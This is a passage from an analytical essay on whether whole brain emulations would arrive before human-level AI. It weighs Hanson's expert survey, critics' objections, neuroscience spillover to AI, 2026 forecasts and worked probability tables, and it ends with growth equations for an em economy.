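The figure of 372 years comes from an answer of 5% given in 2012, which implies 400 years in total, minus the 20 that had already passed and the 8 between 2012 and 2020.

For the 2016 respondents as a whole, extrapolating from past progress gives 2056, the same date as their median direct answer of 40 years. (The date of 2061 comes from a different summary of the survey.) So asking about past progress does not by itself produce long estimates, and their length depends much more on who answers.

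Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The same restriction raises the 2016 estimate from 36 years to 142, though only eight respondents meet it. One explanation is that progress had sped up, as 67% of the respondents thought. Someone who started in 1990 would then be averaging the recent fast years with two slower decades, which would make their estimate a worse guide to the current rate than that of someone who started in 2011 and saw only the fast years. The other explanation AI Impacts offers is that newer researchers overrate the progress they have seen.

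People may also give much the same percentage whatever period they are asked about. An estimate of 24 years corresponds to an answer of about 15% from someone with five years in a subfield, and an estimate of 142 years to about 12% from someone with twenty. If researchers say "ten or fifteen percent" when they mean "some progress, but a long way to go", the estimates will get longer with experience even if nobody has a good idea of the rate of progress. Alexander suspects that people do something similar with dates, choosing a number of years that sounds far enough off. When Grace repeated her survey in 2022, six years after the first, the typical forecast date for a specific milestone was three years later than before.

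The answers for broad and narrow subfields also contradict each other, since machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level twelve years before its parts do. AI Impacts reports 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, which total more than the 107 it used, so at least one of the counts must be wrong. The estimate of 32 years deserves little weight, as does the idea that percentages avoid the inconsistencies Hanson found in dates.

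### Alexander, Chace and McCluskey

In his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favour of informal conversations with a few. He also thought Hanson held AI and brain emulation to different standards. Hanson rejected large surveys of AI experts as biased but, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked any neuroscientists when emulation might be possible and had relied instead on a few hopeful articles by futurists.

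Hanson's reply, Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, doesn't answer the complaint about surveys. He calls the likelihood of ems coming first an auxiliary topic, on which he claims less expertise than on what an em world would be like. His 2019 argument about inconsistent dates is a better answer, and Alexander had partly reached it himself by then. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2017), Alexander concluded from the 77-year gap between the two wordings that it was hard to claim AI experts had a strong opinion at all.

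The complaint about different standards is harder to answer. Meese, the only respondent who studied human vision, reported 5% progress and a slowdown. By Hanson's method of calculation, Meese's field is nearly four centuries from its goal. Hanson could reply that emulation requires models of cells, not an understanding of how vision works. But he would then need to know how fast cell models have been improving, and he didn't ask anyone about that.

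The author Calum Chace, whom Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em*, found it "dogmatic" to insist that AI was making only modest advances and would produce nothing much of interest before ems arrived. Hanson rightly answered that it is no more dogmatic to think ems will probably come first than to think the opposite. A better test of dogmatism is whether he would change his mind, and in 2019 he named some evidence that could change it, such as single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He also wanted someone to track how fast machines were taking over American jobs.

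The most damaging objection came from Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor. He pointed out that "subfield" can mean either a task, such as vision, or an approach to building intelligence. If AI has to master many tasks, it makes sense to look at the median task, and the slow ones may matter even more. But if subfields are rival approaches, a few good ones will make the rest obsolete, so the median approach's rate of improvement doesn't matter. His example was genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by varying and selecting candidates. In 2016 they already looked fairly obsolete compared with neural networks.

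Hanson's list includes both tasks, such as robotic grasping, and items closer to approaches, such as constraint reasoning. His rule of using twenty-year-old definitions keeps recent fads out of the survey, but it also counts approaches that researchers have since abandoned for good reasons. McCluskey estimated about a 15% chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing of ordinary AI.

In Bayesian Investor's *AI Phase Change* (2016), McCluskey also doubted the constant rate, calling Hanson's claim that progress had not accelerated one of the weakest in his book. He discussed J Storrs Hall's hypothesis that AI progress had sped up about a decade earlier, when research moved from universities to industry and researchers had more reason to work on questions that matter. If Hall was right, this change in incentives meant that Hanson's own condition for trusting past progress no longer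 held. McCluskey was less sure that the move had brought AI closer to human intelligence, since a technology can spread quickly without becoming much more capable, as hypertext did in the early 1990s when the internet made it easy to give the software away.

### The record since 2016

The assumption of a constant rate has predicted AI progress poorly. Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 survey that AI reached earlier than the median forecast, and none that it reached on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. AI had already reached a few of them when Grace asked the researchers about them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster at METR, a group that measures AI abilities, reported that predictions made in January 2026 about software engineering looked much too conservative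 a month later.

The assumption that subfields advance separately has held up no better. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey and, according to the judges Alexander cites, met five of the milestones. It could sort long lists of numbers, answer simple factual questions, answer open-ended ones, give good answers where no definite answer exists, and explain the moves of a game-playing program. The surveyed researchers had expected these abilities to take between four and ten years. Explaining a program's moves is at least close to the subfield in which Husfeldt had seen less than 0.5% progress in twenty years. One approach, training a large network on text, produced all five abilities, which is what one would expect if McCluskey's objection is right.

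A defender of Hanson can still dispute the end point, because tests are easier than jobs. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks that hundreds of experts helped build, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, also warns against reading rising test scores as a sign that AI agents are about to take everyone's jobs.

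Hanson made a similar point to Chace about imperfect ems. He said that people on recreational drugs are quite good emulations of normal people but are worth much less at most jobs. An AI that is nearly as good as a human worker might also be worth much less than one. Human-level AI has to do nearly all paid work, so slow progress in robotics could delay it even if programs become very good at office work.

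This is a reasonable case for thinking that human-level AI is further off than the test scores suggest, but it does not justify returning to the original estimate. At 5 to 10% every twenty years, AI would have covered only another 3.5 to 7% of the distance to human level between 2012 and 2026. In 2012, the best demonstration at Hanson's conference was a program whose descriptions of simple videos were usually false. It is very hard to believe that going from there to programs that match experts on realistic work tasks covered only 7% of the distance.

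Hanson later relied on a different argument, based on what the economy pays for. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which he wrote after the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E had appeared, he points out that the economy pays far more for human workers than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and more for computers than for AI. The share going to AI was very low and had risen very slowly. He gives a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI, more than two centuries earlier than the date AI Impacts had calculated from his survey, and says he is pretty sure it won't arrive within thirty years. He still thinks ems are a bit more likely to reach human level first than AI based on language models.

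Pay is in some ways a better measure than test scores, since employers have little reason to pay for a program that can pass an exam but can't do the work. However, it may give very little warning of human-level AI. A program that can do nine-tenths of a job may earn almost nothing until it can do the last tenth, and then replace the worker quickly. AI could also do a large amount of work for a small share of total pay if it were cheap enough. AI's share of pay would therefore probably be low and rising slowly if human-level AI were a century away, but it might look much the same a few years before human-level AI arrived.

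## Whether brain research would produce AI before it produced emulations

Even if ordinary AI advanced as slowly as Hanson's survey suggested, ems might still come second, because the research needed to build them could speed up AI. Suppose neuroscientists working towards an em discovered how the brain learns, and programmers used the discovery to write a human-level program. That program would be brain-inspired AI, which counts as ordinary AI in this comparison, so AI would have arrived before ems.

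The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can build an em without detailed data on brain circuits and detailed models of how the cells in them behave.
2. Those data and models will reveal some of the principles that make brains intelligent.
3. A few principles are enough for brain-inspired AI, whereas an em needs nearly everything to be right.
4. AI developers can therefore use the research before the emulation project is finished, and human-level AI comes first.

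### Where the argument comes from

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom counted this kind of spillover as a benefit. One reason they gave for pursuing emulation was that partial results would be useful for pattern recognition and AI.

By 2014 Bostrom saw the same prospect as a danger, warning in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) that progress towards emulation might instead yield AI that mimics some of the cortex's organisation without reproducing its neurons faithfully. He made a stronger claim in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, writing that emulation efforts would probably lead to such AI before they produced even a distorted copy of a human mind. He thought people already knew several of the brain's principles (it is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it handles perception in a hierarchy of stages) and that perhaps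 only a few more were missing.

Participants in a two-day workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, also thought brain-inspired AI was likely to come before ems. Salamon was less definite in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She divided the inputs to an em into hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and pointed out that all three also speed up brain-like AI. She left open the key question of which of the two they speed up more.

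### Cells, circuits and tangled code

Hanson's main reply is that emulation, which he compares to porting software, requires models of cells, not an understanding of thought. In *Singularity Rising*, James Miller gives the example of a programmer who writes an emulator for an Atari games console. She has to understand the console very well, but that teaches her little about designing a good game. If brains are similar, researchers could learn everything about neurons and still not know how to write an intelligent program.

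Hanson also doubts that people would learn much by looking at the brain's circuits. He compares it to learning to program by inspecting other people's tangled code after a compiler has turned it into machine instructions. He was writing about the period after ems arrive, when researchers could watch every cell in a running mind and experiment with changes, and he doubted that even this would speed up AI by as much as a factor of two relative to other fields. Before ems exist, researchers would have only dead tissue and partial recordings, so his point should apply more strongly.

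Salamon agrees that the brain looks like spaghetti code, but she thinks people could improve it anyway. Evolution improved brains by trying variations, and people can do the same with a digital copy, altering a circuit and keeping whatever works better without needing to understand it.

Hanson's post *Allen & Greaves On Ems* quotes a different objection, from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argue that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. If they are right, ems are further off than Hanson thinks. Spillover would also be more likely, because the emulation project would have to work out how brain circuits function, which AI developers want to know too.

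Research on the worm *C. elegans* provides some evidence for each side. Researchers have learned little from the worm's wiring diagram about how to build intelligent programs, as one would expect from Hanson's comparison, but they also haven't managed to use the diagram to emulate the worm.

I think knowing how a neuron works gets you closer to a mind than knowing how a transistor works. Neurons, unlike transistors, evolved for building intelligence, and the brain is a working example of how to put them together. Extending Hanson's case to say that the two kinds of knowledge are equally unhelpful would at least overlook these differences.

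Hanson's reply is weakest on learning. An em that can hold a job needs cell models that include the rules by which synapses change with experience. Those rules may well be a large part of how the brain learns, so a complete set of cell models could contain what AI developers most want. An Atari console has nothing comparable, since its chips don't write the games. Hanson could still say that the rules would be useless without the brain's inherited structure, and nobody knows enough about either to rule that out.

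An emulation project that is short of data might also end up producing AI without discovering any principle. Researchers have already set some parameters in models of fruit fly vision by training the models to perform a task. If emulation researchers filled the gaps in a model of a human brain the same way, they would be selecting for parts that work, whether or not the brain works like that. Finding something that works is usually easier than finding what evolution found. The result might be a capable program that only loosely resembled a human brain.

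### How the last requirement changes the answer

The strength of the argument also depends on whether cell models or computers will be the last requirement for ems to be met. In Sandberg's timing model, computers come last more often than neuroscience does, but Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and slow progress on learning rules supports her view.

Suppose first that cell models come last. On the roadmap's slower price trend, $1 million buys enough processing in 2042 to run a human brain at the level of firing and connection strengths. Say that this level is sufficient and that scanning is ready by then, but that neuroscientists don't work out the last of the learning rules until 2070. Processing gets ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, so over those 28 years its price falls by a factor of

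10^(28/6.4) ≈ 24,000

The same $1 million would then buy the processing for about 24,000 ems. The world would go from no ems to as many as anyone wanted, with very little warning.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, discuss the corresponding situation for AI. They start from a common argument that computers more powerful than the brain will become cheap within several decades, that human-level software will follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. If the software takes much longer, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and many copies of the first human-level program can run at once. Sandberg pointed out on his blog in October 2010 that the same surplus of hardware could build up before ems if neuroscience were the obstacle. Bostrom suggests that the surplus might be smaller for ems than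 for AI, because ems use computers less efficiently.

This case counts against ems coming first. For 28 years, AI developers would have brain-scale computing for $1 million or less while neuroscientists kept publishing partial learning rules. Developers could test each rule at full scale as soon as it appeared. They could use any combination that learned well, whereas the emulation project would need the combination that human brains use.

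Emulations would arrive gradually if computing power were the last requirement to be met. Suppose an emulation has to track metabolites and neurotransmitters, and scanning and cell models are both complete in 2055. On the slower trend, a $1 billion project could afford the processing for one emulation in 2068, and the price would fall to $1 million in 2087.

Whether AI arrives during the wait depends on how much computing it needs. If brain-inspired AI needs as much chemical detail as an em, its developers have to wait for the same computers, and the finished cell models give them no head start. If they can leave out the chemistry and keep only firing and connection strengths, the computers they need will have been available for $1 million since 2042. In that case, they would have complete cell models and adequate hardware for 13 years before anyone could run the first em, and for 32 years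 before ems were cheap.

Emulation developers would try the same shortcut, but it would probably help them less, because they have to preserve a particular person's skills and sanity, while AI developers have to preserve only whatever makes the system learn. The case in which sufficiently powerful computers arrive last is therefore more favorable to Hanson's view, but only if intelligence turns out to need nearly as much computing as a faithful copy of a brain.

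### What neuroscience has given AI so far

The record so far suggests that brain research contributes little to AI. A 2026 tally lists twenty major innovations in deep learning, the kind of AI that trains large neural networks. Only two have a strong link to neuroscience: the neural network itself, in 1958, and the convolutional network used in vision, in 1989. Five have a weak link, meaning engineers or mathematicians could plausibly have reached them without looking at brains. The other thirteen have no link. They include backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

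Even the apparent successes are not clear-cut. Learning from reward is on Bostrom's list of principles known from the brain, but the best-known algorithm for it, temporal-difference learning, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics in 1988. Neuroscientists found something like it in the brain's dopamine signals nearly a decade later, so in this case the idea went from AI to neuroscience.

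A rough estimate, also from 2026, uses this record to calculate how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the size of the investment relative to a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, which it puts at $1–2 billion:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. The 3% share is a judgement based on the tally and on how small neuroscience budgets are compared with those of AI companies. The 7% is uncertain because estimates of relevant spending vary. If spending is $0.5 billion a year, the figure in the 2025 report on brain emulation, the investment would be 20% of a year's spending and the central estimate would rise to about two days.

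A hundred million dollars is also far less than a human emulation would cost. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $20 billion project would bring AI forward by about five months on the central estimate and a little over two years on the high one. Diminishing returns would probably reduce both figures. A five-month gain would change which technology came first only if the two were already due within five months of each other.

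This calculation has an obvious weakness, because it extrapolates from a period when neuroscientists had little to offer AI developers. Neuroscientists have never had a wiring diagram of a whole mammalian brain, or a reliable account of how its synapses change over a day. A project close to building an em would have both. AI developers might learn very little from the first 80% of the research and a great deal from the next 10%, and an average over past decades would not show this.

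The high version of the estimate includes a breakthrough of this kind. It assumes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies an insight worth five years of AI progress, which averages to a gain of one year per decade, or 10%. But the average is misleading here, because in most decades neuroscience would make no difference to whether AI or emulation came first, and in one out of five it could make a difference of five years.

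Some investors seem to think the search for a breakthrough is worth funding. The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has described collecting brain data at several scales to find the brain's "core algorithm". This shows that some people are ready to use such an algorithm, but not that one exists. Hanson, who thinks intelligence consists of a great many tricks, would expect them not to find one.

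Brain research seems likely to determine which comes first only if ordinary AI has stalled because it lacks a few ideas that the brain contains. If AI developers can reach human level without those ideas, they don't need the emulation project's help. If Hanson is right that there are no such ideas, only a long list of tricks, the project can give them a few tricks but not a shortcut. The argument is therefore a good reason to be less confident that ems would come first if AI progress were slow, but a weak reason to expect AI much sooner.

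### Whether emulation research does more harm than good

Some people who worry about AI have concluded that nobody should try to build ems, even though they would welcome a finished one. They reason that a faithful em would have human values and might help people handle more dangerous kinds of AI. But a project to build one would produce many useful fragments before a whole mind, and AI developers are better placed than anyone to exploit them. Such a project is much more likely to get part of the way than to succeed, so it would most likely speed up AI without producing an em.

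Opinion on this has varied with who was asked and which arguments they had heard. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to advanced AI. Participants in the 2011 workshop made a collective best guess that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because they thought work on it would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner. They reached this conclusion even though they put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI built from scratch came first.

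According to Eth's 2017 comparison of routes to human-level AI, Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI less safe than either ems or AI designed from the ground up. His reason, as given in The Conversation, is that programmers could get brain-inspired AI to work without fully understanding it.

Supporters of emulation can answer that some of the research is safer than the rest. A wiring diagram records what one brain looks like without explaining how it learns, and even some opponents accept that mapping may do little harm. But a project would probably also need the learning rules, since opponents point out that an em without them would be about as useful as the language models people already have. The rules would be hard to keep secret in a project of that size, because staff change jobs and news that something is possible encourages others to try it.

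Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) notes that earlier discussions of this danger reached no consensus. If the one-day estimate is roughly right, a $100 million programme does very little harm of this kind, and opponents need a reason to think the next discoveries in neuroscience will be far more useful to AI than past ones. The difficulty of learning rules may give them one, but nobody has yet found a rule that would test it.

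## Which comes first on the evidence of 2026

Brain research could determine which comes first if ordinary AI stalled for lack of a few ideas, but by October 2026 it had not. METR rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and looks for the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, these took about 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

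Results from real work are less dramatic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to improve substantially by 2030, but expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, against about 2% in the usual medium-run forecasts. AI that could do nearly all paid work at no greater cost than people would probably raise growth much more, so these respondents don't seem to expect human-level AI to be in wide use by 2030.

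AI still seems to fall short of human level in several ways. A program that succeeds half the time needs someone to check its work. Robots cannot yet do most manual jobs. AI systems also tend to need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, which is a serious handicap in jobs where unfamiliar problems come up every day.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, suggests that people should revise the longer forecasts if AI can finish software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened. METR's last usable figure on the first is about two working days, and Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development.

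### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did five years ago. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, now centre on the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) within one to four years. But forecasters mean different things by AGI. The table gives figures from the forecasting site Metaculus, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), and from a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite.

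| Forecasters | What would have to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A "first general AI system" that passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
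| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

None of these matches the human level that matters for Hanson's argument. The Metaculus system would not have to hold a job or be cheap to run, so it could arrive well before AI that does nearly all paid work. The institute's definition excludes manual work but requires better-than-typical performance in everything else.

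The median date of 2050 is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the institute's experts gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. However, the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The researchers' answers are the oldest in the table. They appeared in a journal in October 2025 but date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The two dates the researchers gave are 69 years apart, compared with 77 years for the equivalent answers in 2016, so AI researchers are still about as inconsistent on this as they were when Hanson complained about it.

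Individual opinions can change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". His second remark was about programming rather than all paid work, but a forecast that depends so much on the latest product is weak evidence about the 2040s.

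A few people have put money on the question. In August 2026 three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Two others, including the economist Benjamin Moll, staked $240,000 that it would not. By the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the first group should expect to profit if the chance is above

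60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

and the second group if it is below. Human-level AI could arrive by 2033 without producing such growth in time, so the bet doesn't settle when AI will arrive. It does show that informed people disagree about whether the chance of an economic explosion within seven years is more or less than one in five.

### Which kind of digital mind experts expect first

Those forecasts cover only AI. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, came closer to asking which would come first. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a typical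 human's capacity for welfare. Each respondent divided 100% among four possibilities.

| First digital mind | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning system | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation, human or animal | 15% | 18.0% |
| Another type, such as a neuromorphic or quantum system | 10% | 12.2% |
| There will never be one | 20% | 24.5% |

Excluding the chance that there will never be a digital mind, brain simulation gets between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining probability.

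Respondents put brain simulations second because they expected them to come late, not because they doubted that a simulated brain could be conscious. Their median probability that some brain simulation could have experiences was 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems. Some pointed out that machine learning systems already exist and attract far more investment. Others mentioned the state of brain scanning and computing, or the record of large projects such as the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and, in one respondent's view, failed to deliver on its ambitions. Another reason was that AI might speed up emulation, in which case capable AI would already exist. One respondent commented that emulations would come first only if machine learning "hits a wall".

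The survey is about consciousness, so its figures need some adjustment before they can be applied to jobs. Someone who thinks ordinary AI will do all paid work by 2035 without ever being conscious could reasonably expect the first digital mind to be a brain simulation, and their answer would then overstate the chance that ems reach human level first. The error could also go the other way, if a language model became conscious long before it could do most jobs. But 89% of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so the overstatement is probably the larger error. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

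A more direct question got a much lower estimate. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked Metaculus users whether ems would come before AGI built from scratch. In autumn 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson, who had bet on ems, a 3% chance of winning. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* likewise says researchers tend to think the first AGI will not be an emulation.

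### Combining two sets of dates

If the median date for AI is decades earlier than the median date for ems, ems come first only if AI is unusually late or ems are unusually early. The medians alone aren't enough to calculate how likely that is.

The probabilities in the next table are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. The em dates are for cheap ems of skilled people and have a median in the 2080s, which fits a best guess of the second half of this century. The table uses four sets of dates for human-level ordinary AI. "Early" has a median in the 2030s, as Metaculus users might expect. "Early, long tail" has the same median but includes a one-in-four chance that AI doesn't arrive this century. "Late" roughly follows the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and "very late" is meant to fit Hanson's median of 2150.

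| Arrival | Cheap ems | AI: early | AI: early, long tail | AI: late | AI: very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 2% | 70% | 55% | 25% | 2% |
| 2040–2059 | 13% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 2060–2079 | 30% | 5% | 5% | 17% | 8% |
| 2080–2099 | 25% | 5% | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 30% | 5% | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| Chance that ems come first, before 2100 | | 10% | 23% | 29% | 61% |
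| Chance that neither comes before 2100 | | 1.5% | 7.5% | 6% | 22.5% |

To get the chance that ems come first, take each period in turn and multiply the chance that ems arrive in it by the chance that AI has not yet arrived. AI has not arrived if it comes in a later period. If both come in the same period, assume that each is equally likely to be first, and count half. With early AI dates, this gives

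0.02 × (0.30 + 0.35) + 0.13 × (0.15 + 0.075) + 0.30 × (0.10 + 0.025) + 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.025) ≈ 0.10

and with very late ones

0.02 × (0.98 + 0.01) + 0.13 × (0.93 + 0.025) + 0.30 × (0.85 + 0.04) + 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.05) ≈ 0.61

The two early columns both have medians in the 2030s, but the long tail in one of them more than doubles the chance that ems come first. Moving from that column to the late one, whose median is about twenty years later, adds only six percentage points. So even someone who is confident that AI will probably arrive in the 2030s needs to estimate how late it might arrive otherwise in order to judge the chance that ems come first.

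The calculation treats the two dates as independent, which probably makes it too favourable to ems. A war, a shortage of chips or a general decline in research would delay both technologies. As emulation researchers got close to success, AI developers could also use their discoveries. The evidence of 2026 fits the two early columns best. Allowing for shared delays, a chance of about one in ten that ems come first seems reasonable. That is between the Metaculus figure of 3% and the 15% in Caviola and Saad's survey.

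### How Hanson's view has changed

In 2016 Hanson thought ems would probably come first, within about a century, while ordinary AI would take two to four centuries. He has also bet on the order with Joshua Fox at even odds. By Hanson's account, they will settle the bet when machines of at least human-level general intelligence first control more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson wins if emulation-based machines control more computing power than other machines do. The stake is whatever $3,000 in a stock market fund has become by then. In doubtful cases, they agreed to ask whether the machines are closer to an emulation of the connections in a particular brain or to the algorithms in AI journals.

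His reason for taking the bet broadened his comparison with porting software. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have accumulated an enormous amount of detail that fits the details of their surroundings, so people usually adapt them instead of designing new ones. The human mind is one of the most intricate systems of this kind, and the world economy has adapted to it.

The argument is weaker against language models, which also inherit a great deal of human detail, but from writing rather than from a brain. Two of Hanson's examples are languages and legal codes, and a language model learns both in training. But it misses what people know and never write down, which may be a large part of many jobs.

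In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought human-level AI was almost here. Some heads of AI companies now think it is, though he could fairly reply that they have products to sell. He also bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. According to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), he lost. This loss counts for more than misjudging a test score would, because Hanson himself recommends watching what customers pay for instead of what AI can do in demos.

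Hanson's statement that ems are "a bit more likely" to come first than AI based on language models probably dates from 2022 or early 2023, judging by the systems he mentions. It compares emulation only with language models, so some other kind of ordinary AI could still be more likely to come first than either. AISafety.info lists him as still expecting, in 2024, that ems would come before other cheap AGI.

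By 2026 Hanson was more guarded. In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview in which he calls *The Age of Em* ten years old, he said that an em was "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but still had "a substantial chance" of being it. He also said that the scenario had at least a 1% chance, but that figure is the minimum he thinks would justify a book and shouldn't be read as his estimate.

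He added that he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future in his book would be delayed longer than he had hoped. This seems to have less to do with language models than with his expectation that falling birth rates will drastically slow innovation. The topics of his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution include "a several century innovation pause" and full human-level AI "in the next 60-90 years". In a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he put the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". Hanson has become less confident that ems will come first, but he does not expect human-level AI in the 2030s.

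### What could still put emulations first

Earlier AI booms faded, and ordinary AI might stall for a very long time. Developers have been improving it by spending more and more on computing, and that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. Language models might also turn out to be a poor basis for learning on the job or controlling robots, however large they become.

But the stall would have to last for decades. If AI stopped improving in 2030 and cheap ems arrived in 2075, the stall would last 45 years, about three times as long as the deep learning boom has lasted since 2012. Researchers could use that time to try other approaches, with help from whatever neuroscientists had learned. If AI stalled because computers stopped getting cheaper, ems would be delayed too. A general pause in innovation of the kind Hanson fears would also delay ems, unless the last steps towards ems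 were much easier than the last steps towards AI.

Governments could also halt AI development without restricting emulation. After a disaster involving AI, brain mapping might look like harmless medical research, and people who think ems would be safer would have a strong argument for exempting them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says that most of the value of early investment in emulation depends on a global moratorium on AI and on ems greatly reducing the danger from AI, and it treats both as unlikely.

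A halt would have to hold in every country with advanced computing until ems were ready, which might mean the second half of the century. Rules that stopped AI but not ems would also be hard to write. Large computing clusters are probably the easiest thing to police, and the first human emulations would need them too. If governments acted out of concern for conscious machines, ems would be the first thing they banned. Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds, and their respondents were divided but leaned slightly in favour. Such a moratorium would stop ems but still allow AI that nobody believed to be conscious.

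The other possibility is that someone spends far more on emulation, which would be easy to afford because the field is so small. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counted fewer than 500 people in the world working specifically on it, and a single billion-dollar grant would be many times the field's usual annual funding. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so moving even a modest amount of that to emulation could transform the field.

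Money would help most with scanning, because a project can run thousands of microscopes side by side. It would help less with working out the rules of learning, which takes long observation and testing. If extra spending halved the time to Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation, from about 22 years to 11, the emulation would arrive around 2037. That is still after the Metaculus date for general AI, and the emulation would still not be a copy of any particular skilled worker. A partly finished project could also end up helping AI more than emulation.

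The effect of the spending would depend on when AI arrives. If the spending brought every em date in the worked example forward by about twenty years, the five chances for ems would become 15%, 30%, 25%, 10% and 20%. This assumption is generous, as it gives cheap ems a 15% chance of arriving before 2040. The chance that ems come first would then rise from 10% to 20% with early AI dates, and from 29% to 45% with late ones.

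## How fast an economy of emulations would grow

If ems do come first, the length of their era depends on how fast their economy grows. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes it doubles every month, 180 times as fast as the world economy does today. He bases this figure on the pace of past economic eras and on the speed of factories. He also has a theory of why growth would jump.

### Workers that factories can make

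In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson points out that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but workers take far longer to raise and train. Extra machines are little use without people to run them, so today's economy has to grow mainly through innovation. Once ems can do nearly every job, factories that make computers and robot bodies also make workers.

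Economists often approximate total output as

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital and to wages. If labour stays fixed, doubling the capital raises output by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26%. Output falls further behind capital with every doubling, so investment alone can't keep the economy growing.

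Now suppose the workers are ems, and the economy builds b of them for each unit of capital, so that L = bK. Then

Y = A × K^(1/3) × (bK)^(2/3) = BK, where B = A × b^(2/3)

Doubling the capital now doubles output. If owners reinvest a share s of output, and capital wears out at a rate d, then

growth rate g = sB − d

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

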